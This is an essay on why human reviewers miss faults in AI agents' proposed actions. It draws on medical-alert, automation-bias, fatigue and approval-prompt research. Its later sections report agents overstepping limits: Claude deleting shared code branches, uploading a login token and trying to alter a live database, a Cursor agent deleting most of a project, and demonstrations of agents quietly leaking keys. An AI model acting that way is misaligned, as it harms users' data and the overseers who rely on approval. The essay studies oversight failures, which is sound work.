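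"Physician approved override" records who approved the override but not why, and the other eight entries in that style are no more informative. "Physician Clinical Judgement" doesn't specify what the judgment was. Doctors had to give a reason, but they could choose the entry for no reason. They could give a medical explanation only in free text, and 68% of the free-text entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". About 4,300 entries were readable, or roughly one override in a thousand, and some of these were no more informative than "allowed by doctor".

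Although the reasons were poorly recorded, two pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the overrides judged 79.5% of them appropriate. This figure doesn't represent the hospitals as a whole, because the sample included similar numbers of most alert types and only 37 duplicate-drug alerts. Approval differed widely between types, at 86.5% for duplicate-drug overrides and only 43.2% for those involving newly recorded allergies. Reviewers can't use the reason codes to find the dangerous overrides, since a doctor could pick "Physician Approved Override" for either kind.

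Both the menu and the number of alerts may have contributed. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers 6,551 overrides at a hospital where the recorded reasons were medical, such as adjusting the dose. Only 13% of the overrides had no recorded reason. That hospital had both better options and far fewer overrides, so comparing it with Riyadh can't separate the two causes. Riyadh's menu is not entirely unusual, though, because Poly and colleagues found "provider approved" and "physician aware" among the reasons in other studies.

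Better options still leave many gaps. The American primary-care prescribers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had four medical reasons to choose from and still chose "other" for a fifth of overrides, mostly without explaining it. (The researchers sampled the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so their colleagues may have been more forthcoming.)

Though few, the 18 explanations they did write revealed two situations for which the menu had no option. In four of them, the patient no longer took one of the two drugs, so the alert was based on an outdated medication list. In six, another clinician had recommended the drug. Free text is a poor way to collect statistics from people in a hurry, but a maintainer who reads a few dozen comments may discover which options are missing.

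A sensible reason can also turn out to be false. The same researchers checked 121 appropriate overrides in which the prescriber had chosen "Will monitor as recommended", and found that only 43 prescribers had done the monitoring. Of 35 entries in which prescribers said they would adjust the dose, 21 led to an adjustment. Some prescribers may have meant what they entered and then forgotten. As Wright and colleagues point out, a reason like this requires the user to take a further step after the alert has closed, unless the software helps. A reviewer who picks "bad timing" makes a similar promise to reconsider, which is another reason for the software to bring the proposal back itself.

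### Rare reasons and customised lists

A reason that few people use can still be valuable. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined six intensive care units where giving a reason was optional. One of the six available reasons, "inaccurate warning", is the closest hospital equivalent to "wrong facts". Only 22 of the 493 clinicians used it, for 268 of 26,501 overrides (1.0%).

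The researchers examined the 93 of these overrides that concerned allergies, doses or drug interactions.

| Type of alert | Overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 48 | 40 |
| Dose | 30 | 21 |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 61 |

The allergy results show how useful the code can be, since anyone who investigated these 48 overrides would usually have found a real problem. In one case, someone had entered a severe reaction to seafood as an allergy to iodine, which triggered a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. But staff corrected only one of the allergy entries while the patients were in intensive care, so the same false warnings could return.

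The result for drug interactions is hard to interpret because the researchers counted an override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk, however rare the harm. They acknowledge that few interaction warnings could be inaccurate by that standard. They suggest that doctors may have considered the warnings inaccurate because intensive care patients are closely observed. If so, the doctors were using "inaccurate" to mean "not a good enough reason to change the treatment here", and they couldn't explain this because the software didn't let them add a comment to a coded reason. The same code therefore seems to have meant different things for allergies and interactions. Someone analysing why reviewers reject an AI agent's actions should likewise check whether they use "wrong facts" in the same way for emails as for payments.

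Showing people only relevant reasons might help with this. In *Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts*, Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues (2015) had 22 clinicians each use a customised and a non-customised list, in random order. Across 1,829 alerts, the clinicians more often gave reasons that fitted the type of alert when they used the customised list. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* puts the improvement at about 12%.

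This result supports customised lists less than it seems to, because even a random click gives a fitting reason when every option suits the alert. The researchers also found no difference in nonsense entries, so careless answers didn't clearly decline. Clinicians typed more free text with the customised list, although better options would presumably reduce the need to type.

Customising a rejection menu would also move its options around, and practised reviewers need them in fixed positions. A reasonable compromise is to keep the six main reasons fixed and customise only the details. After a reviewer chooses "bad timing", for example, the software could offer "after surgery" for a drug order and "after the last invoice" for an email to the auditor.

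### How the question affects the decision

Asking for a reason can also change what people decide. The best evidence comes from a trial by Meeker and colleagues (2016), which tried to reduce the use of antibiotics for illnesses they don't help, such as flu. The 18-month trial involved 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. In some practices, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for one of these illnesses had to type a justification.

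The review *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes how this prompt worked in an earlier pilot. The prompt summarised the treatment guidelines and warned clinicians that colleagues would be able to read their justification in the patient's record. If a clinician left the justification blank, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the antibiotic didn't have to give a justification.

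In the main trial, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in the practices that required a justification, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. After adjustment, requiring a justification accounted for a reduction of 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

The pilot had found no such effect. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole study, but the fall was not significantly linked to any of the three methods tested. The pilot was too small to cast much doubt on the later trial. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of both, gives the pilot's odds ratio as 0.98 (1 means no effect), with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29, so the true effect could have been to halve the odds of prescribing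 or to double them.

The effect in the main trial mostly disappeared once clinicians no longer had to give a justification. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the practices for 12 months after the trial. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the practices that had required a justification and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices, according to Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*. The gap shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6, so clinicians apparently hadn't formed a lasting habit of prescribing less.

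The trial can't show which part of the prompt worked. It could have been the typing, the reminder of the guidelines or the thought of a colleague reading the justification. Picking a reason code with one click involves much less of these, so it should have a smaller effect. But the trial suggests the effect would be in the same direction, with people doing less of whatever they have to justify.

### Accountability and automation bias

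Having to justify their decisions might also make people check a machine's advice more carefully, which they often need to do. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with a computer that announced events and recommended actions. Those with the computer knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. But when the two conflicted, they followed the computer in 3.92 out of 6 cases on average, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times. A reviewer who approves a faulty proposal despite contrary evidence on the screen makes the same mistake.

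In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

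Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) came closer to testing a reason prompt by asking people, in two experiments, to justify their judgments on randomly chosen trials. The requirement made people less confident without making them more accurate or changing how they reached their judgments. Wilkins notes in a thesis that it is also uncertain how well the older findings apply to modern automation.

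The antibiotics trial doesn't contradict these weak results, because its clinicians had an easier task. The trial counted only illnesses for which antibiotics were inappropriate, so the prompt could succeed just by making clinicians more reluctant to prescribe (a shift in criterion), even if they got no better at telling when antibiotics were needed (their sensitivity). An AI agent's proposals include both sound and faulty ones, so such a shift reduces one kind of error and makes the other more common.

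### When rejecting costs more than approving

The antibiotic prompt added effort to the action the researchers wanted to discourage, whereas a prompt that appears only after a rejection makes approval easier than rejection.

A simple model shows how this changes a reviewer's decisions. Suppose the reviewer rejects a proposal whenever rejecting it seems less costly than approving it. That happens when

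p · L + e > (1 − p) · D + c

which rearranges to

p > (D + c − e) / (L + D)

- p is the probability, in the reviewer's opinion, that the proposal is faulty.
- L is the cost of approving a faulty proposal.
- D is the cost of blocking a sound one.
- c is the effort of explaining a rejection.
- e is the effort of explaining an approval.

Suppose a reviewer feels approving a faulty proposal as a loss of 10 (L) and rejecting a sound one as a loss of 1 (D). If neither choice requires a reason, the reviewer rejects any proposal with more than a 9% chance of being faulty. If explaining a rejection adds a burden of 2 on the same scale and approving requires no explanation, the threshold rises to 27%. The reviewer then approves proposals with a 9% to 27% chance of being faulty, which they would have rejected before with the same information.

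The effect is larger for reviewers who would suffer little from a mistake. If L is 3, the same requirement raises the threshold from 25% to 75%. People probably don't weigh effort against consequences this neatly, and no study here measured these quantities for reviewers of AI. But the model is useful for comparing remedies. In it, the bias depends only on the difference between c and e, so a designer can reduce it by making rejections easier to explain or by making some approvals harder.

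Making reasons optional lets reviewers skip the extra effort, but it can distort the record. Suppose reviewers reject 100 proposals, 60 because they are inappropriate and 40 because the timing is bad. They give reasons for 30% of the inappropriate proposals, which take some thought to explain, and 60% of the badly timed ones. The log then has 18 entries for "inappropriate" and 24 for "bad timing", so the less common problem looks more common. Optional reasons are good for finding faults to investigate, as "Inaccurate warning" was for allergies, but unreliable for estimating how common each fault is.

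The interface can also let the reviewer reject first and explain later. One click stops the proposal, and the question about the reason appears afterwards without blocking the next proposal. This has a clear safety advantage, because the reviewer never has to fill in a form while deciding whether to stop a dangerous action. But the reviewer still has to answer the questions eventually. A reviewer who knows that 20 are waiting may start to avoid further rejections, or answer them all with the same code.

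The delay should therefore be short, ideally until the reviewer next has a few free seconds. Reviewers should also know in advance that they will be asked for a reason. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to justify a decision they haven't yet made, whereas people who learn afterwards that they must justify it tend to defend what they did. If the reviewer never answers, the software should keep the proposal blocked and leave the reason blank, because a default such as "inappropriate" would create false evidence about the agent. None of the studies above tested rejecting first and explaining later, so a team that adopts this design should compare its rejection rate with that of an interface that asks for the reason immediately.

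Software can also offset the bias by occasionally asking for a reason after an approval, so that approvals take longer too. Suppose a rejection takes 2 seconds to explain and an approval takes 10. To cancel the bias completely, the software would have to ask about one approval in five, which adds an average of 2 seconds to each approval. With 279 approvals an hour, this would take 9.3 minutes of each hour, which is a lot for reviewers who are already short of time. Asking a quicker question more often, or a slower one less often, wouldn't change the total, because approvals would still have to take an average of 2 extra seconds each.

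Asking only about risky approvals, such as those that send data outside the organisation or can't be undone, is more efficient. If these make up 5% of approvals, spending 10 seconds on each takes 2.3 minutes an hour. Ordinary approvals would still take slightly less effort than rejections, but the bias would disappear or even reverse where a missed fault does the most harm. This is also the closest equivalent to the antibiotic prompt. The results from Hoffmann and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would make judgments much more accurate, and reviewers may well start typing "looks fine" once the question becomes familiar.

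The simplest remedy may be to have reviewers reject a proposal by choosing a reason. The screen would show "Approve" next to the six reasons, instead of a single "Reject" button followed by a menu, and clicking any reason would stop the proposal. Approving and rejecting would then take one click each, and the only extra effort would be deciding which reason applies. A reviewer who senses danger before working out what is wrong would also need a plain "Stop" button, which would put the action on hold before asking for a reason.

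## Time pressure and the different kinds of fatigue

However easy it is to reject a proposal, the reviewer first has to notice that something is wrong with it. When reviewers stop noticing, people tend to blame fatigue, but the word covers at least five different problems:

- *Time pressure*: the reviewer has too few seconds for each proposal.
- *Habituation*: the reviewer has seen so many similar prompts that each one gets a weaker response.
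- *Vigilance decrement*: the reviewer has watched for rare events for a long time and now detects fewer of them.
- *Rare faults*: so few proposals are faulty that the reviewer stops looking hard for faults.
- *Decision fatigue*: making many decisions supposedly makes later ones worse.

Some kinds of reviewer fatigue have little to do with being tired. A break may help someone who has watched a screen for two hours, but it doesn't add seconds to each decision or make faults more common. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also used the word "fatigue" loosely, linking alert fatigue to time pressure, information overload and alerts that didn't fit their work. One clinician described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and having no interest just then in an alert to update the resuscitation status, which a well-rested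 clinician would have dismissed too.

### Too little time for each proposal

People who are short of time can check fewer facts, so they tend to settle for an answer that is already available. If an AI's recommendation is on the screen, they may settle for that. The first suggestion people see pulls their judgment towards it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Moving away from that suggestion takes effort and time.

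Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* with logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants under time pressure saw a countdown for the session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, although they could go over the 60 seconds. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed. The table gives results from their second experiment, with 316 participants.

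| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle, AI's advice shown first | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Overreliance, AI's advice shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Overreliance, person answers first | 36% | 44% |
| Accuracy score, AI's advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy score, no AI | 66% | 51% |

Reviewers usually see an agent's proposal before they have formed a view, so the condition that showed the AI's advice first is the closest match. In that condition, overreliance rose by 18 percentage points, but accuracy hardly changed because the AI was usually right and following it saved time. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would miss the overreliance among its hurried reviewers.

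The first experiment, with 159 participants, found a smaller rise (51% to 56%) that could have been due to chance. Each participant alternated between blocks with and without the clocks, and those who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after the clocks disappeared, which may have hidden some of the effect. This also suggests that testing reviewers in a quiet hour after a rush won't show an organisation how they work without pressure.

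In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave experts much less time. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance by how far the final estimate moved from the expert's original towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

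The specialists abandoned correct answers equally often with and without the countdown. In each condition, they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 19 of 280 assessments (7%). An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. The answers they switched to were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but this difference is only suggestive because each group had just 19 cases and the errors varied widely. The 7% figure understates how often a wrong estimate misled an expert who would otherwise have been correct, because the 280 assessments include all those in which the AI was right.

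Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered alone, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. When they had less time for this last step, they usually relied on the AI less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) similarly summarises research on time pressure as showing that people were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had longer to decide.

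One interpretation of these results is that time pressure makes people more likely to keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if they saw it first and their own if they had already answered. This may not explain every result. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced it, and suggest that the effect depends on the task.

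Haste is predicted to raise the unsafe approval rate for most reviewers. But a doctor who settled on a treatment before the agent proposed a different one might instead reject the proposal too quickly.

### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation is a form of learning. Its standard definition, given in *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects*, excludes responses that weaken because the senses or muscles are tired. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned that the prompt rarely requires anything of them.

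In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people while showing them 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each in random order. Another 20 screens appeared only once, which helped the researchers check that any decline in brain activity wasn't just general tiredness. Activity changed steadily over the six showings in 15 brain areas, falling in 13 and rising in two. The researchers think the increases may reflect mind-wandering.

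Some brain areas responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens, but their response to warnings faded about as quickly. Making a prompt look alarming may therefore attract more attention without holding it for longer. But participants only pressed a key to show whether each image was familiar, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have made worse decisions about the warnings.

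In one study cited in the review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent on a message also fell, from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because people need less time to reread a message they already know. But in an approval prompt, the command changes while the frame around it stays the same, so a reviewer who recognises the frame may not read the command.

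Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) provide the best field evidence on repetition in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, who received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care (such as vaccinations) and 326,000 drug alerts. They compared two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts: overload, in which too many uninformative messages make it hard to pick out the useful ones, and desensitisation, in which clinicians get used to a particular alert over time.

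The results favoured overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. But acceptance didn't consistently decline after a new reminder was introduced. Of the six new reminders with enough data, only the one for flu vaccination had an early peak followed by a fall, and more patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by later in the season.

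Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, especially since these clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year and may have become used to alerts in general. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Embi and Leonard (2012) of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for research. The response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference to acceptance. The study had no data on time pressure, so this doesn't show that time pressure is harmless. A clinician can see few patients in a year and still have to rush each visit.

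Clinicians who overrode a drug alert once overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, and for reminders the figure was 87.9%. This could equally be habituation or consistency, since a doctor with a good reason to override an alert in March may still have that reason in June. Similarly, if an agent asks ten times for permission to edit the same folder and the reviewer quickly approves each request, the reviewer may be applying one considered decision or may never have considered the request at all.

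### The vigilance decrement

In the Second World War, radar operators sometimes missed signals from submarines towards the end of a watch. Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force and published the classic experiment in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. After that, performance changed little.

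Observers often miss more signals later in a watch. One common explanation is that continuous watching uses up attention faster than people can restore it. Another is that the task is so dull that their minds wander. Later research also separated a loss of sensitivity (the ability to tell signals from other events) from a change in criterion (how much evidence people require before reporting a signal). The extra misses are often partly due to a stricter criterion, which also reduces false alarms. Parasuraman (1979) found that sensitivity itself fell when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

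Mackworth's experiment is closest to the work of someone who watches an agent run and steps in if something goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how much this person has to follow, including the agent's written reasoning, the tools it chooses and its exchanges with other programs. It can all appear faster than anyone can read it. The theory predicts that this overseer will miss more faults after half an hour than at the start.

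The prediction is less clear for reviewers who answer approval prompts. An approval prompt stops the agent until the reviewer answers, whereas nothing told Mackworth's observers when to look. A reviewer can still miss a fault, but the cause may then be habituation or the rarity of faults.

### Faults that reviewers miss because they are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have just started searching. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find a tool among other objects on a cluttered background, and varied only how often a tool was present.

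| Images containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When nearly every image is empty, people learn to give up the search sooner and say "nothing there". They also want more evidence before reporting a find. In later experiments with simulated luggage X-rays, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people missed more weapons when weapons were rare but also raised fewer false alarms. Their criterion for reporting a weapon had changed, but they could still tell a weapon from a hairdryer about as well as before.

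Some of the misses may have come from pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the task but let people correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Those participants had noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder searches, people still missed many rare targets even though they could correct their answers. Giving reviewers a few seconds to undo an approval would let them fix slips like these, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who had stopped looking.

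If reviewing proposals works like searching images, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's faults as the agent becomes more reliable. Suppose the share of faulty proposals falls from 10% to 1%. At Wolfe's miss rates, reviewers would go from missing 16 faults in every 1,000 proposals to missing 3. The improvement is still well worth having, but missed faults would fall only by a factor of about five, while faults fall by a factor of ten. The calculation is only illustrative, because finding a hammer in a picture is much simpler than judging whether a patient should have a blood thinner.

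The same effect matters when interpreting experiments on approval prompts. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants approved 55% of the malicious proposals, even though half of all proposals were malicious, which should have kept them alert. People may well approve a larger share in ordinary use, where malicious proposals are much rarer.

### Decision fatigue and the parole judges

*Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. The idea grew out of Roy Baumeister's theory that self-control and decision-making use up a limited resource. The theory has done badly in large replications. Hagger and colleagues (2016) reported that the underlying effect was close to zero on average when 23 laboratories tested it on more than 2,000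 people.

A version of the idea could be true even if there is no limited resource. People who have been thinking hard for hours may find more thinking unpleasant and look for ways to avoid it. An easy default, such as refusing parole or approving a command, would then become more attractive.

The most famous evidence is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which covers 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers suggested that tired judges chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he was.

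This conclusion depends on the order of the cases being unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings and found that the two were related. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

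Glöckner (2016) raised a different objection, using a simulation to show that sensible time management could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings without any fatigue. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be short ones, which tend to be refusals. The judges may still have become harsher as they tired, but the original figures almost certainly exaggerate the effect.

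Medical studies have similar problems. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 from healthcare and only two from courts. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites findings that doctors prescribe more antibiotics as a shift goes on and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. But patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early, and a doctor who is running late has a reason to hurry besides fatigue.

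Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, add that researchers have been too free to choose what counts as evidence. If nurses' calls get shorter during a shift, researchers can say that tired nurses gather less information, and if the calls get longer, that tired nurses think more slowly. Since either result would seem to support decision fatigue, a convincing test has to specify the expected result in advance.

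Their own test did this, using the records of a Swedish telephone service in which specialised nurses judge how urgently callers need care. Before the main analysis, the researchers registered two predictions. They predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their *personal default*, the urgency level each nurse gave most often overall, and that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings on average, as the safe choice.

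To separate fatigue from the time of day, the researchers compared nurses nearing the end of a morning shift with nurses just starting an afternoon shift. The shifts overlapped, and during that period callers were assigned to nurses almost at random. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks in busy periods. In all the main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

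This is much stronger evidence than the parole study, though it covers one service and two predictions. Andersson and colleagues accept that a weaker or more specific effect could exist. The nurses also talked to a different person on every call, which is more engaging than reading one command after another. The study gives little reason to limit how many decisions a reviewer makes in a day, but it didn't test the other four problems, so it doesn't show that reviewers can work indefinitely without a break.

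### Telling the five problems apart

Reviewers' mistakes look the same in a log whatever caused them, so to identify the cause, an organisation has to examine when the mistakes happen or change the working conditions.

| Problem | Misses increase with | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Fewer seconds per proposal | Reviewers catch more faults at once when they have more time |
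| Habituation | The number of similar prompts seen | Attention recovers when the prompt changes, even though the shift continues |
| Vigilance decrement | Time since the last break from watching | A break helps, even if the reviewer has answered few prompts |
| Rare faults | A lower share of faulty proposals | Misses are common from the first minutes and fall when faults become more common |
| Decision fatigue | The number of earlier decisions | Reviewers with more decisions behind them do worse than colleagues on similar cases at the same hour |

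Ordinary logs rarely separate these causes. After seven hours at 300 proposals an hour, a reviewer has answered 2,100 proposals, has been watching for a long time, and may face a longer queue than in the morning. If misses rise during the day, any of three or four explanations could be correct. Overlapping shifts like those in Sweden make the time of day and the difficulty of the work similar for fresh and tired reviewers, but they don't distinguish habituation from decision fatigue. To separate those two, the organisation could change how the prompt looks for some reviewers but not others.

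Mitchell and colleagues describe a problem that develops more slowly and would not show up in any of these comparisons. They argue that people who let an agent do their work gradually lose the skill to judge it, and that a programmer who no longer writes code finds it harder to spot bad code. Their paper argues from earlier research and presents no new data. If they are right, a well-rested, unhurried and attentive reviewer could still miss the fault, and a break wouldn't help.

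### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and by default it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and uses the figure to argue for automatic screening of the agent's actions. The post doesn't state how many users or prompts the figure covers, over what period, or what counts as accepting.

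Even if the figure is accurate, it can't show whether users were paying attention. The table describes four invented reviewers who each answer 1,000 prompts and approve 930 of them.

| Reviewer | Faulty proposals | Faulty ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Unsafe approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 70 | 63 | 7 | 10% |
| Rejects at random | 70 | 5 | 65 | 93% |
| Catches only obvious faults | 200 | 60 | 10 | 70% |
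| Careful but too suspicious | 10 | 9 | 61 | 10% |

The overall approval rate is a weighted average of two others:

A = f · u + (1 − f) · s

Here A is the overall approval rate, f is the share of proposals that are faulty, u is the unsafe approval rate, and s is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer approves. Knowing that A is 93% still leaves f, u and s unknown. A high approval rate is desirable if the agent is usually right.

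Claude Code's users rejected only 7% of prompts, so if more than 7% deserved rejection, they must have approved some that they shouldn't have. Their 93% approval rate is an average across faulty and sound proposals, so they must have approved at least 93% of one kind or the other. With a conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues' participants approved less than 93% of each kind, so Claude Code's users approve at least one kind more readily than those participants did. But this could simply be because half of the prompts in the experiment were attacks.

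Breaking the figure down by risk would be much more informative. Suppose 6% of prompts concern risky actions such as deleting files. Users who approve 95% of the ordinary prompts and 60% of the risky ones approve 93% overall, and so do users who approve 93% of each kind. The first group is evidently reading the prompts. It would also help to know how much users differ and whether they answer faster as a session goes on. It would be most useful to have experts judge a sample of approved actions without knowing what the user decided, because that would give an estimate of the unsafe approval rate.

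Anthropic may already have some of this evidence. To test its screening, it collected 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. If Anthropic published how many of the 52 actions employees had refused at a prompt and how many they had approved, readers could make a first estimate of how often people catch such actions. That estimate would be too high, because the collection leaves out actions that nobody noticed.

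Anthropic also reports from its internal incident log that Claude has deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. These incidents show that the agent sometimes proposes actions worth stopping. But the post doesn't say whether anyone approved those actions at a prompt, so they aren't evidence that approval failed.

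### Reports of agents damaging files

Public reports of damage provide more detail about how approval fails. Among the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the researchers counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105. Besides the 80 that involved automatic approval, 31 involved a prompt that didn't give the user enough information. (Some reports had both problems.)

The uninformative prompts are a separate problem from fatigue. In one report, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was asked to replace a word in a file and presented a long chain of commands for approval. In another, the prompt showed only "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets any code hidden in that script run. Even a rested, careful reviewer with plenty of time might approve it. Before blaming fatigue for a missed fault, an organisation should check whether the fault was visible on the screen.

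The researchers compare automatic approval to decision fatigue. The comparison is loose, because someone who turns prompts off has made one decision, possibly while alert. Whether that decision was good depends on what the agent does next. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

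Mistakes like this can do serious damage. Of the cases in which the researchers knew whether the files could be recovered, 40% involved permanent loss, and in 23% the user lost everything affected. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but about one in ten noticed only later. Another 8% never noticed, mostly in cases where security researchers were demonstrating how an agent could quietly leak passwords or keys.

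These percentages don't measure how often approval fails, because people post about disasters and not about the thousands of commands that did no harm. An AI agent assigned many of the labels, although the researchers checked and corrected them. The reports are most useful as a list of ways approval can fail.

### Signs of fatigue in the record

None of the experiments above tracked reason codes over a shift, so the effect of fatigue on recorded reasons is partly guesswork. The likely signs of fatigue are that reviewers choose the same code more and more often, answer faster and reject less, although each of these also has a harmless explanation.

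Andersson and colleagues' personal default is a good measure of drift towards one code. The organisation finds each reviewer's most common reason and checks whether its share of the entries grows during a shift. In the table below, a reviewer with a load of 300 proposals an hour rejects 21 of them in the first hour. The numbers are invented, and the agent in the example makes the same mistakes all day.

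| Recorded reason | First hour | Seventh hour: careless choice of reason | Seventh hour: missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Bad timing | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Illegal | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total rejections | 21 | 21 | 14 |
| Share marked "inappropriate" | 57% | 86% | 86% |

The share marked "inappropriate" rises to 86% in both versions of the seventh hour. The careless reviewer still stops every faulty action but records the wrong reason for some of them. The reviewer who misses faults lets seven more faulty actions through each hour, and the reasons recorded for the 14 still stopped may all be correct. Checking the accuracy of the recorded reasons would therefore make the more dangerous reviewer look better.

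The agent's timing also appears to have improved in both versions, since "bad timing" falls from six entries to one or two. But timing faults may be among the first that a tired reviewer misses, because spotting them can mean checking an operating schedule as well as reading the order. An engineer who saw the log might stop working on the agent's timing because the reviewers had stopped noticing the faults.

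The total number of rejections distinguishes the two versions here only because the agent's mistakes stay constant. In practice, rejections may fall because the agent has learned from earlier rejections or because the work on the late shift is easier. The reviewer may also have become less suspicious and stopped rejecting sound proposals, which would be an improvement. Comparing reviewers who are at different points in their shifts but handle similar proposals at the same hour rules out some of these explanations.

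Faster answers are just as ambiguous. Practised reviewers choose quickly from a familiar menu, and AI help can speed people up even without time pressure. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people made diagnoses faster with AI support, though they slowed down when the stakes were higher. A gradual gain in speed over several weeks is probably practice. Speed that increases during each shift and drops back after a break is more suspicious, especially if reviewers spend no more time on risky proposals than on harmless ones.

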